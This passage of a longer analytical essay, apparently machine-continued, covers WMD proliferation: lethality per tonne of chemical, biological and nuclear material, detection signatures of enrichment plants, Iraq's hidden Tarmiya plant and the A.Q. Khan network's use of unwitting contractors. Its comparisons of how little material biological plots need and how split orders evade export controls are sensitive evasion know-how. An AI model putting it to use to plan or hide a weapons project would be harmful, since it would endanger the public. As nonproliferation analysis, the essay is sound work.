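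Experts disagree about how far those skills can be taught in writing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a written method leaves out tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people cannot fully put into words. Some of it belongs to individuals, and some exists only in a team that has worked together, so it tends to disappear when the team splits up. If she is right, the 1993 table makes biological weapons look easier to make than they are, because it treats published techniques and available personnel as most of what a programme needs.

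Her main example is the Soviet anthrax programme. One institute designed the weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Production there still took five years. The staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the original site came to work with them, and they then had to adapt the method to local conditions.

By contrast, Brent and McKelvey argue in their RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is a serious objection to the idea that only established teams can do difficult technical work. But it involved chemistry rather than living organisms, and he knew the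 whole plan and did the syntheses himself.

A determined individual may therefore learn more than the sceptics expect, while a group of strangers may still struggle to combine what each knows. Stepnogorsk is the closer parallel to a fragmented project, because one group had to make what another had designed. But the two sites belonged to the same state programme, and the designers could travel to the factory to help. Contractors who did not know what they were making could hardly ask for that kind of help.

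## Calculations: how much material mass harm requires

Contractors who don't know a project's purpose may be unable to solve its technical problems, but they can still buy, transport and store materials. The amount of this work depends largely on how much material the weapon needs. Someone has to order, transport, store and handle every tonne, and each of those jobs gives another person a chance to notice something suspicious.

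If each one-tonne order had a 2 per cent chance of being reported, the invented figure used earlier, ten orders would all go unreported about 82 per cent of the time, and a hundred orders about 13 per cent. Dividing the purchases among more suppliers makes each order smaller but leaves the total unchanged. The material also has to be brought together before anyone can use it, so whoever looks after the warehouse will see the full quantity.

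The law also treats quantity as evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires that toxic chemicals have a permitted purpose and that their "types and quantities" fit that purpose, according to the definition quoted in *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. A laboratory may have a good explanation for a few grams of a toxic chemical, but that explanation would not cover several tonnes.

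Whether a quantity looks large depends on the customer. A large chemical works could order a hundred tonnes of a common industrial chemical without surprising anyone, but one tonne delivered to a rented garage might worry the driver.

### The official amounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the standard figure for how much missing material could make a nuclear weapon possible. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The significant quantity differs from the critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for unavoidable losses during processing.

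The glossary also defines "protracted diversion" as removing nuclear material in small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period. Each loss might look trivial, but the IAEA expects inspectors to find signs of the diversion when they compare what came in, what went out and what remains.

Chemical weapons need far more material. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an arsenal with substantial military capability requires hundreds of tonnes of agent. Iraq's programme was that large. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities*, United Nations inspectors destroyed or accounted for 690 tonnes of chemical agents after the 1991 Gulf War, along with 3,000 tonnes of ingredients and 40,000 munitions. The ingredients alone would have filled 150 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each.

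At the other extreme, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that as little as a few kilograms of a biological agent could matter militarily. A state would not need a large stockpile of agent either, because it could grow more from a small starting culture, but it would still need a stock of munitions to fill.

These figures measure different things. The IAEA's is for one bomb, the chemical figure is for an army's arsenal, and the biological figure is roughly the smallest amount a military planner would take seriously. Killing thousands of people in a city would not require an army's arsenal, so a fair comparison has to start from the amount of harm.

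### Deaths from one delivery

The Office of Technology Assessment made such a comparison by estimating how many people one missile or aircraft load would kill. It assumed between 3,000 and 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre. The table's second column gives the estimates for middling conditions, as reprinted in Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016). The last column gives the office's full range for the same load under better and worse conditions.

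| One delivery | Deaths in middling conditions | Deaths across all conditions considered |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, one tonne of nerve agent | 400 to 800 | 300 to 8,000 |
| Biological, a tenth of that weight | 420,000 to 1,400,000 | 130,000 to 3,000,000 |
| Nuclear, about the power of the Hiroshima bomb | 23,000 to 80,000 | No other case given |
| Nuclear, a hydrogen bomb 80 times as powerful | 570,000 to 1,900,000 | No other case given |

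The office called its assumptions somewhat arbitrary. It also assumed that the chemical and biological deliveries were highly efficient, so those rows are closer to what a capable air force might achieve than to an improvised attack. Far fewer people would die from either type of weapon if they had warning and protection.

The nuclear and biological death tolls equal the affected area multiplied by the population density, but the chemical toll does not. The chemical area was 0.8 square kilometres, which at the same densities would hold between 2,400 and 8,000 people, six to ten times the published deaths. Either the area or the death toll is probably a mistake, and Brookings repeats both. Even the larger toll is less than a hundredth of the biological one.

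A separate estimate gives a similar ranking. Fetter (1991), in *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, compared different warheads on the same missile, starting from the German V-2, which carried about a tonne of explosive. The 518 V-2s that landed in London killed 2,754 people, or about five each. Fetter estimated that a Hiroshima-sized nuclear warhead would be roughly 10,000 times as deadly as a conventional one. That would mean about 50,000 deaths, which is within the official range. He thought a chemical warhead could kill as many people as dozens or hundreds of conventional missiles, and a biological one could cause casualties on the scale of a small nuclear weapon. The agreement offers some reassurance, but the estimates are not fully independent because Fetter also reviewed the office's report.

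Fetter's article also shows that the death toll from a particular attack can differ widely from the average. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles with smaller warheads at Tel Aviv. Based on the wartime London figures, Fetter would have expected about 0.7 deaths per impact, given that people had warning. But 11 impacts in Israel caused one death, and another missile hit an American barracks and killed dozens of soldiers.

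### How harm grows with the amount

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a nuclear weapon produces no nuclear yield unless a critical mass comes together fast and precisely enough. An orchestrator with half the necessary material therefore has no nuclear weapon, and officials who intercept one essential shipment may prevent the explosion completely.

Above the threshold, deaths rise more slowly than explosive power. The hydrogen bomb in the table is 80 times as powerful as the smaller bomb but kills only about 24 times as many people. Fetter used a similar rule for conventional explosives, in which eight times the energy causes about four times the deaths.

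Chemical weapons have no such threshold. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, their lethality is roughly proportional to the amount released. A group with half the agent could therefore still do about half the harm, so seizing part of the material saves lives but does not end the danger. The office applied the same rule to biological agents, although it can hold only for diseases that do not spread from person to person. Even for those diseases, exposing the same people twice does not kill twice as many.

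With a contagious disease, the amount released determines only how many people fall ill first. If each patient infects R others on average, the number of new cases after k rounds of infection is

first cases × R^k

If R is 2, ten first cases lead to about 10,000 new cases in the tenth round, and a thousand first cases pass that level in the fourth. Starting with a hundredth of the cases therefore delays the outbreak by less than seven rounds. If R is only 0.5, the outbreak shrinks, and ten first cases lead to about twenty cases in total. The difference comes from R, which depends on the disease and on how people behave, and hardly at all on how much material the attacker had.

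The formula overestimates infections in later rounds, because people become immune, avoid each other or receive treatment. A very small outbreak may die out by chance. Even so, seizing 99 per cent of a contagious agent might only delay an epidemic, whereas seizing 99 per cent of a chemical agent would prevent nearly all the harm.

The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the agents usually considered for warfare infect people without spreading between them. Armies have had reasons to avoid contagious agents, since a contagious disease might spread too slowly to affect a battle, return to the attacker's own population, or reach neutral and allied countries. The office added that a clandestine terrorist might not care about these problems. The official estimate of a few kilograms is therefore a poor guide to terrorist use of a contagious agent, which is the case that worries many people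 most.

### The same harm by weight

We can use the death estimates to compare how much material each route would need to kill the same number of people. The standard is the smaller nuclear bomb's toll of 23,000 to 80,000 deaths, and we measure mass relative to the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in a significant quantity, which counts as 1.

At the published rate, matching the bomb would take about 60 to 100 one-tonne chemical deliveries. If the larger chemical toll is correct, about ten would be enough. Ten tonnes is 400 times the weight of the uranium-235, and 100 tonnes is 4,000 times its weight. Fetter's ratio implies that matching the bomb with conventional explosive would take about 10,000 tonnes. The calculated biological amount weighs less than the uranium.

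| Material | Weight for roughly the same deaths (uranium-235 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Biological agent that does not spread between people | Less than 1 |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 1 |
| Chemical agent | 400 to 4,000 |
| Conventional explosive | About 400,000 |

These ratios are rough and assume middling conditions. A significant quantity is also a planning figure for inspectors and doesn't correspond to a bomb of exactly this power. In the worst conditions the office considered, the chemical amount would be much smaller, but still tens or hundreds of times the weight of the uranium.

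Conventional explosives leave by far the largest trail, because an attacker would need thousands of tonnes and a way to deliver them. The V-2s that killed 2,754 people in London carried over 500 tonnes of explosives in total, and Germany had an arms industry to build the rockets. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the Allied fire-bombing of Tokyo killed up to 100,000 people, but a private group could hardly acquire a fleet of bombers through subcontractors.

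A chemical attack on the scale of a nuclear bomb would also involve bulk purchases, larger than the weight of the finished agent suggests, because its makers must buy the ingredients. The Office of Technology Assessment listed such purchases as possible signs of a production capability that might lead to an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But mass harm, as defined here, begins at thousands of deaths, which a few tonnes of agent could cause on the office's figures, or a single tonne in the worst conditions. A plot of that size would need much less than an army does, and some of its purchases might go unnoticed among the chemical industry's ordinary orders.

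The nuclear row is misleading unless the project buys or steals finished material. One person could lift 25 kilograms, but making highly enriched uranium requires far more natural uranium. The IAEA sets the significant quantity of natural uranium at 10 tonnes, 400 times the weight of the uranium-235 in the finished material. A project that makes its own material would therefore handle most of the mass early on, and would also need an enrichment plant and the energy to run it. A thief would avoid these requirements and save time. The IAEA estimates that converting highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components would take days, compared with months for low-enriched uranium, if everything else were ready.

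A biological project has no stage that requires tonnes of unusual material. An official who looked only for large purchases would have some chance of detecting a chemical plot, a better chance with a home-made nuclear bomb, and very little chance with a biological plot.

### Losses and failed batches

A group can need much more material than a calculation suggests because so much may be wasted. It may spoil several batches, lose material in storage and deliver the rest so badly that little reaches anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Iraq, with a state's resources, had difficulty making one nerve agent and produced another of poor quality. Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failures suggest that a private group may waste far more than a government would.

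This is a good reason to distrust the death estimates as predictions, but it affects the comparison between routes less. If every route lost 99 per cent of its material, each would need a hundred times as much, and the ratios would stay the same. Losses are unlikely to be equal. But on the mid-range figures, even with the larger chemical death toll, a biological project would need more material by weight than a chemical one only if it wasted more than 99.9 per cent of its material and the chemical project wasted none.

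The gap between biological agents and fissile material is much smaller. The IAEA's figure already allows for processing losses, while the biological estimate assumes efficient delivery, so ordinary waste could easily reverse the order of those two rows. The biological estimates of the mass required may also be too high. Elsewhere, the Office of Technology Assessment cited animal tests in which one biological agent was about 100,000 times as potent as nerve agent by weight, several times the gap implied by the office's own death estimates.

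Waste is also different from complete failure. A group that recovers only one per cent of a working agent can compensate by making more, but making more does not help if the product is harmless. The ratios leave out the chance that the process never works, which depends on skill. They also measure only how much material there is to notice, not whether a supplier will be suspicious. A supplier may fill a ten-tonne order without question or telephone the police about a ten-gram one.

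Failures in a chemical project leave more evidence, because the group has to buy more ingredients and may have to return to suppliers who remember the previous order. In a biological project, the replacement purchases might be too small for anyone to notice.

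## Measurement: signs of scale and energy that remain after a project is split

A plant that makes weapons material occupies land, draws electricity, gives off heat, produces waste and needs staff, all of which people outside it can measure. These effects depend on what the plant does and hardly at all on how many contractors supplied it. For example, a thousand machines use the same power whether one workshop made them all or a hundred workshops made ten each.

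The manufacturing method makes no difference either. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery considers whether 3D printing would help a country hide a uranium enrichment plant. Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. Montgomery points out that a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges.

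### Who can see what

| Sign | Who could observe it | Innocent activities that resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The power company; satellites, if there is a large substation | Metal smelting, data centres |
| Heat | Infrared satellites | Power stations, steelworks |
| Buildings | Satellites, neighbours, builders | Factories, warehouses |
| Waste and leaks | Inspectors taking samples; air-monitoring stations | Civilian nuclear plants, production of medical isotopes |
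| Workforce | Intelligence agencies, relatives, former colleagues | Any large employer |

The power company usually has the best information about electricity use, since it measures how much each customer uses. But it may not know what the power is for, and a large new connection stands out less than it did in the 1990s because data centres have spread. The company is also a more useful source of evidence against a private group than against a government, since a government may own the company.

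Almost all the electricity an enrichment plant uses ends up as heat, which satellites can measure without anyone's permission. *Uranium Signatures*, a reference page from GlobalSecurity, describes heat as a nonspecific sign, most useful for tracking when a known plant starts up or shuts down. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar warm building needs other evidence before concluding that it contains an enrichment plant.

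Leaks are rarer but reveal more about a plant's purpose. In MIT News' *Explained*, Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that plutonium production is easier to detect than enrichment because plutonium nearly always comes from reactors, which produce a lot of heat and release small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton. An enrichment plant occasionally leaks a gas that turns into a dust found only around uranium processing. Kemp would like to place cheap sensors around a country and use weather data to trace any dust back to a few buildings, which inspectors could then ask to visit. But the sensors would have to be extremely sensitive, and engineers had yet to develop the technology when he described it.

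Experts have disagreed about how much such monitoring can achieve. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that monitoring could greatly improve the detection of secret work at known sites and significantly improve the chances of finding unknown sites. Kemp's review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reported that nobody had deployed a robust system, because of high costs, detector limits, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals. Both can be right if sampling works well for inspectors on site but poorly for sensors many kilometres away.

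People can also reveal a project, and unlike physical signs, they can explain what they have seen. Kemp says that the most powerful insights into Iran's nuclear programme have come from traditional intelligence, although he considers it unreliable in closed societies such as North Korea. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes many people and a long time, so intelligence agencies have some chance of hearing about it.

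Most of these signs are strongest while a country is producing nuclear material. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) found that this stage is the best time to detect a project, and that developing and testing a weapon's components gives far fewer signs. A project becomes somewhat easier to detect again if the country deploys many weapons, because it may need new training, security and support. A group that wanted only one bomb would never reach that stage, so defenders would have to notice its project early.

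### From Oak Ridge to the centrifuge

The American wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) compares this plant with the kind of centrifuge plant that became possible by the 1960s. The first three rows of the table come from that comparison, which Milan (2025) reprints in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The last row gives commonly published figures for the two methods.

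| | Diffusion plant at Oak Ridge | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Building | 44 acres under one roof | The size of a high-school cafeteria |
| Power | Nearly three times the electricity used by Detroit | One diesel generator |
| Energy per unit of enrichment work | About 2,500 kilowatt-hours | About 50 kilowatt-hours |

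The first three rows exaggerate the technical change because the plants served different purposes. Oak Ridge was part of a vast national effort, while Kemp's centrifuge plant would make enough material for one bomb a year. The last row is a fairer comparison because it shows electricity per unit of enrichment work, which accounts for both the amount of uranium and how far it is enriched. By that measure, the electricity needed for the same result fell by a factor of about 50, so a centrifuge plant would need about 2 megawatts to do the same work as a diffusion plant that uses 100.

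Waste heat fell with it. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre of floor, roughly as much as a catering business. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000. A diffusion plant would stand out in an infrared image, but a small centrifuge plant might look like any other industrial building. A larger one may still stand out, and Montgomery writes that heat probably led to the discovery of a covert enrichment site at Kangson in North Korea.

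Centrifuges reduced the energy needed for enrichment far more than the uranium needed. They still have to process about 10 tonnes of natural uranium for one bomb, nearly all of which ends up as waste. Inspectors who account for natural uranium before it reaches an enrichment plant might therefore notice that some is missing even if they can't find the plant.

### Iraq's electromagnetic programme

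The best-known failure to detect a government's enrichment programme involved one of the oldest and most energy-intensive methods, so centrifuges alone don't explain how such a programme can stay hidden.

Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that they began a secret enrichment programme because Israeli aircraft had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, estimated that the whole nuclear effort had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and had cost between $5 billion and $10 billion over a decade.

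Iraq investigated several enrichment methods but relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. This method sends a beam of charged uranium through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, separating it from the rest. American scientists had used it at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, but experts had long considered it an unpromising choice for a new programme. It suited Iraq because electricity was cheap there and the country's large hydroelectric stations were idle much of the time.

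Iraqi scientists developed the machines at Tuwaitha, a declared research site where IAEA inspectors regularly checked two reactors. The inspectors' job was to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and they had no routine way to look for anything else. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and Davis and Kay found no record that any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had asked for one in Iraq.

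Any research laboratory could have bought the materials and equipment. Davis and Kay left open whether the quantities should have made intelligence agencies suspicious. A laboratory might need a few such items, but a full-sized plant needed far more, and only someone who saw the total could have noticed the difference.

The main plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, and Davis and Kay put its cost at $2 billion to $3 billion. A Yugoslav company built it to Iraqi requirements, and Iraq then used the plans to build a copy at Ash Sharqat. The largest building at Tarmiya measured about 80 by 120 metres. Two more buildings beside it had about 130 transformers, each rated at one megawatt, and the site had its own 175-megawatt substation. Anyone who installed that equipment must have realised the building would use a great deal of power, but would not necessarily have known why.

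During the 1991 war, the coalition identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the coalition that the site was important. The coalition destroyed Tarmiya and its twin in large air raids without knowing that Tarmiya was Iraq's main enrichment plant.

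Inspectors visited the ruins in May 1991 and soon ruled out centrifuges and missiles. The power supply and layout suggested electromagnetic separation. During their visit, a man fled Iraq and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge project of that kind. His account made what the inspectors were seeing much easier to understand, although some outside experts still found it hard to believe.

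Iraq continued to deny everything. In June, observers saw lorries moving large circular objects that looked like parts of magnets. Guards kept the inspectors out of one military site for three days, and it was empty when they got in. On 28 June, the inspectors arrived at another site without warning. The guards refused to let them in but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 lorries leaving by the back. Other inspectors caught up with the convoy and photographed it, although Iraqi security men fired at them. Iraq then admitted to its enrichment programmes. In September, a team led by Kay found the weapons programme's purchasing and personnel records in central Baghdad, across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months.

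Only 8 of the planned 70 machines at Tarmiya were running when the bombing began. By Iraq's account, the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent, well below weapons grade. At full capacity it could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq would have reached that level of production.

*If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article from July 1991, suggested that Iraq might already have massive amounts of enriched uranium, which the inspectors' figures do not support. The article also argued that American intelligence may have seen the activity but certainly did not recognise it for what it was, and this claim has held up better.

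Davis and Kay blame intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts for overlooking the method. Analysts also underestimated how much modern electronics could improve it, and American sympathy for Iraq during its war with Iran may have made them less attentive. The strongest energy sign, heat, was missing because the Tarmiya plant had barely started. The GlobalSecurity page suggests that satellites might well have detected it once the plant was running. Before then, an analyst would have had to look at the buildings and transformers and think of a method that most experts had dismissed.

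The size of the workforce did not expose the programme either. At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model, if 27,000 people all knew a secret for ten years, the chance that at least one of them would expose it is about two in three. But many of Iraq's workers probably knew much less than the whole secret, and those who did know it lived in a police state. The defector who helped the inspectors left only after the war. Iraq's success in keeping the secret is therefore weak evidence that a company or an AI system could do the same.

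Iraq and South Africa ran secret nuclear weapons programmes in the 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from these cases that, with enough money and effort, a country can hide the size and details of a nuclear programme, but not all evidence that it exists.

### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Tarmiya at full capacity would have produced about as much as one or two of Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge plants. If outsiders could miss a site with a 175-megawatt substation, they might well miss a plant that ran on a diesel generator. Kemp goes further and concludes that governments can no longer prevent proliferation by controlling centrifuge technology.

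He bases this on the history of centrifuges. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that technology had once been a barrier, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make a basic centrifuge. Kemp's abstract says that nearly all states could make such a machine without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

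Because a small plant is also hard to find, Kemp doubts that better detection would solve the problem. He would pay more attention to why governments want nuclear weapons, including fear of other countries and desire for status. Most countries that developed centrifuges never built a bomb, which suggests to him that the decision to build one depends more on politics than on ability.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees but stresses that Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls. Jenkins explains in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that controls can force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time solving problems, and can keep it from building high-performance machines. He counts 13 states, out of the 20 that had built enrichment facilities, that did so without outside help. Delay is useful if it gives inspectors or diplomats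 time to act.

Montgomery challenges this more directly, arguing that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation because countries that bought designs and parts struggled to use them and gave intelligence agencies new warning signs. His main example is the Khan network. He cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines themselves.

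This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a country can get a bomb quickly by buying what it needs, but it is less effective against Kemp, whose main concern is countries that make their own machines and so don't leave the same trail of foreign purchases. Although their conclusions differ, Kemp and Montgomery both think management matters. Kemp says a country still has to know how to run a research programme, and that a lack of this knowledge seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Montgomery blames many failures on poor management and missing practical knowledge.

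The centrifuge greatly reduces the signs that satellites can see, but Kemp's small plant still needs a few dozen skilled people who work together and presumably know what their work is for. An orchestrator could hardly divide that work among strangers. All of Kemp's cases are national programmes, so they don't show that a private group could do the same.

### Chemical and biological work from a distance

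Making chemical or biological weapons involves no equivalent of uranium enrichment, which takes a huge number of repeated steps to separate two almost identical forms of uranium. Chemical agents are made through reactions broadly like those used in industry, and microbes multiply by themselves if they have nutrients. Neither process requires an unusual amount of electricity.

An infrared image would not show which factory was making a chemical agent, because many ordinary factories can be just as large, hot and well supplied with power. Defenders would learn more from samples taken on site or from purchase records that show the total quantity of ingredients.

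Biological work leaves even less to measure. A facility that grows a few kilograms of an agent could use no more power than a small brewery, and it may also have few workers. Satellite images might show that a government had built a guarded research site, but not what its scientists were working on.

### What satellites and data analysis have changed

Outside observers can now see much that only governments could see in 1991. Montgomery (2025) notes that independent analysts have used commercial images to identify North Korean launch sites and find new Chinese missile fields in the Gobi desert. Machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) can search large collections of images for anything unusual and pass the results to a person.

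He still expects new technology to have little net effect on proliferation. Some trials of machine learning have gone well, but one system that searched news articles for signs of nuclear activity missed known risks. Analysts may hesitate to trust software when they can't see how it reached its results, and other people can use AI to fake images and documents. Governments also learn from published discoveries which kinds of site outsiders can recognise. A launch site or missile field is easier to identify than a small centrifuge plant because it has few civilian counterparts.

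Better data can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Montgomery compares North Korea's and Iraq's orders for aluminium tubes, which can be used as centrifuge parts. North Korea's order turned out to be a good sign of an enrichment programme, and samples it later gave the American government carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Iraq's order was a misleading sign, because its tubes were for rocket motors.

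The number of innocent buildings makes such mistakes likely. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which hides an enrichment plant, and a computer search flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Analysts would have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate. If a second, unrelated sign also appeared in 1 per cent of innocent buildings, only about ten would show both. But the signs of a real plant are often related. A building that uses a lot of electricity also gives off a lot of heat, so checking its heat after its power use would rule out far fewer buildings than this calculation suggests. A trace of uranium in the air or a former employee's report would be much more useful, because neither depends on how much power the building uses.

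## Case: the A.Q. Khan network and its centrifuge parts

An enrichment plant gives off heat and draws power only after it is built. Before that, the main activity is ordering and making parts. The network around the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan spread that work over more than a dozen countries. Some of the people involved knew what the parts were for and many apparently did not, so the case is a good test of how far someone can split up a nuclear project.

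A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out uranium-235, but one machine enriches the gas only slightly and handles very little of it. Engineers therefore connect many machines in a cascade, where some further enrich gas from other machines and some work side by side to handle more of it. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that 500 of Pakistan's older centrifuges could make only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. At that rate, making enough for one bomb a year would take about 2,000 machines.

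Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a newer and faster type, enough for roughly ten bombs a year. Each had about 100 different parts, so the order came to about a million parts. Such an order is easy to divide because a workshop can make thousands of copies of one part without seeing the machine it belongs to.

### From buying to selling

Khan learned centrifuge technology in the Netherlands, where from 1972 he worked for a company that served Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, describes how he repeatedly visited a Urenco plant without official clearance. He also spent a total of 16 days alone with secret documents that his employers wanted him to translate. He left for Pakistan in December 1975. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer,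 2005), he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

The contacts mattered because Pakistan did not have the industry to make the equipment itself. Two Dutch companies sold it 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes, although the Dutch government had asked them not to. The government had no specific ban on the sale, and the companies did not want to lose such a large order. The companies almost certainly knew the order was suspect, because officials had told them of their concern. Pakistan also tried to buy electrical equipment of a type that ordinary industry uses, but British officials began to investigate because the specifications suited only enrichment centrifuges.

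In the mid-1980s, Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. The total was a clue, and Breivik and Toft report that it puzzled Western intelligence agencies. But they apparently believed Khan was working only for Pakistan, so they did not realise he had started to export. He also had older machines to sell, because Pakistan was moving to a faster model.

Iran became the network's first major customer in the late 1980s, and North Korea followed. Khan also offered to help Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. By the end of the 1990s, the network could supply centrifuges, nuclear weapon designs, and advice on smuggling and on running a plant.

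The network's chief organiser was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir later told the Malaysian police that the network was loose and had no real hierarchy. Breivik and Toft describe a web of friends, relatives and business partners. The only time most of them were in the same place was at Tahir's wedding, which Khan paid for.

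### Dividing the Libyan order

Libya turned Khan down in 1984 because the work seemed too demanding for its scientists and industry, but it went back to him in the 1990s. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's final report on the Libyan programme, records that in 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type and parts for another 200. In 2000, it ordered 5,000 of the newer machines, and later doubled the order.

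Earlier customers had mostly received second-hand machines from Pakistan. An order of this size needed new machines, and the network had much of the manufacturing done in other countries. The IAEA found that the know-how came from one source, while intermediaries subcontracted the manufacturing and arranged the shipping. It listed 13 countries from which equipment or parts had come.

Albright and Hinderstein count roughly half a dozen main workshops, each chosen for the parts it could make. Workshops in Turkey assembled electrical components, one in Malaysia made stationary parts, and one in South Africa built the system that would feed gas into the centrifuges and draw it off. The workshops sent most of their products to Dubai with false statements about the final user, and the network repackaged them there and sent them on to Libya. A worker in Malaysia therefore saw a Dubai address on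 the crate and had no reason to suspect that the parts were going to Libya.

Splitting production among workshops also weakened export controls. Breivik and Toft note that most Western countries controlled complete centrifuges and their major parts, but not the basic components. An official who checked one small component against a control list might have correctly concluded that it needed no licence, and no single government saw what all the workshops were making.

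### The factory in Malaysia

The Malaysian workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of an oil-services group, with about 30 permanent staff at a factory near Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published the main official account of the case. In 2001, Tahir offered the company a contract for parts he said were for the oil and gas industry, and the staff believed the customer was in Dubai.

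The contract was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million according to the Taipei Times. Laufer gives the value as $13 million, probably because someone mistook ringgit for dollars. SCOPE made 14 kinds of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

Laufer says the contract covered 25,000 parts, or 2.5 per cent of the million or so that Libya needed. Albright and Hinderstein put SCOPE's share at 15 per cent. They may have been counting kinds of part, since SCOPE's 14 of the roughly 100 kinds is close to 15 per cent. By either figure, a company with 30 employees made a noticeable share of the parts for a nuclear plant.

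Besides drawings, the company had help from Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who joined the factory as a full-time consultant in April 2002 under an arrangement made by Tahir. Tinner's father had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner chose and set up machines, recommended which metal to buy and took an active part in production. The Taipei Times reported, citing the police, that SCOPE had built the factory to fill this order. The network therefore helped to equip the workshop and placed its own man there, rather than just sending a job to an existing workshop.

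Tinner took back his drawings whenever the workers finished a component, telling them he was protecting trade secrets. Many staff said he also deleted technical drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his personnel file and the hard disk from the computer he had used. The police found that none of this had aroused suspicion while he was there. Real companies do protect their designs, so his explanation would have sounded reasonable to a machinist.

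In February 2004, SCOPE's managers invited journalists to the factory. The factory manager said he had made many parts that were more difficult. "To me, they were just normal parts," he said. A spokeswoman held up a polished piece of metal and said it could be an ashtray. She said the customer had never told SCOPE what the parts were for, and SCOPE had never asked. The company did not check its clients' backgrounds, although its contract protected it from liability if the client did something illegal. It had not sought an export permit because nothing about the order seemed unusual. The spokeswoman said SCOPE would have no reason to refuse a similar order in future.

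### Was SCOPE really unwitting?

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know they were making centrifuge parts. They also stressed that the seized components could not by themselves form a complete centrifuge. The rotating parts were missing, and SCOPE lacked the skill to make them.

This is true, but it doesn't show much about what the managers knew, because no contractor in a fragmented project makes the complete product. The finding is better evidence of how the network divided the work, since SCOPE's parts were among the easier to explain. A technician who received the rotating parts would probably have had more reason to wonder what the machine was.

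The police also showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at two Malaysian nuclear institutions. The specialists said that even trained people would struggle to confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge, because other industries could use them. To confirm it, those people would have needed to see all or much of the assembly, or to know that a secret network was supplying Libya. If the specialists were right, no step in SCOPE's work would have revealed what the parts were for.

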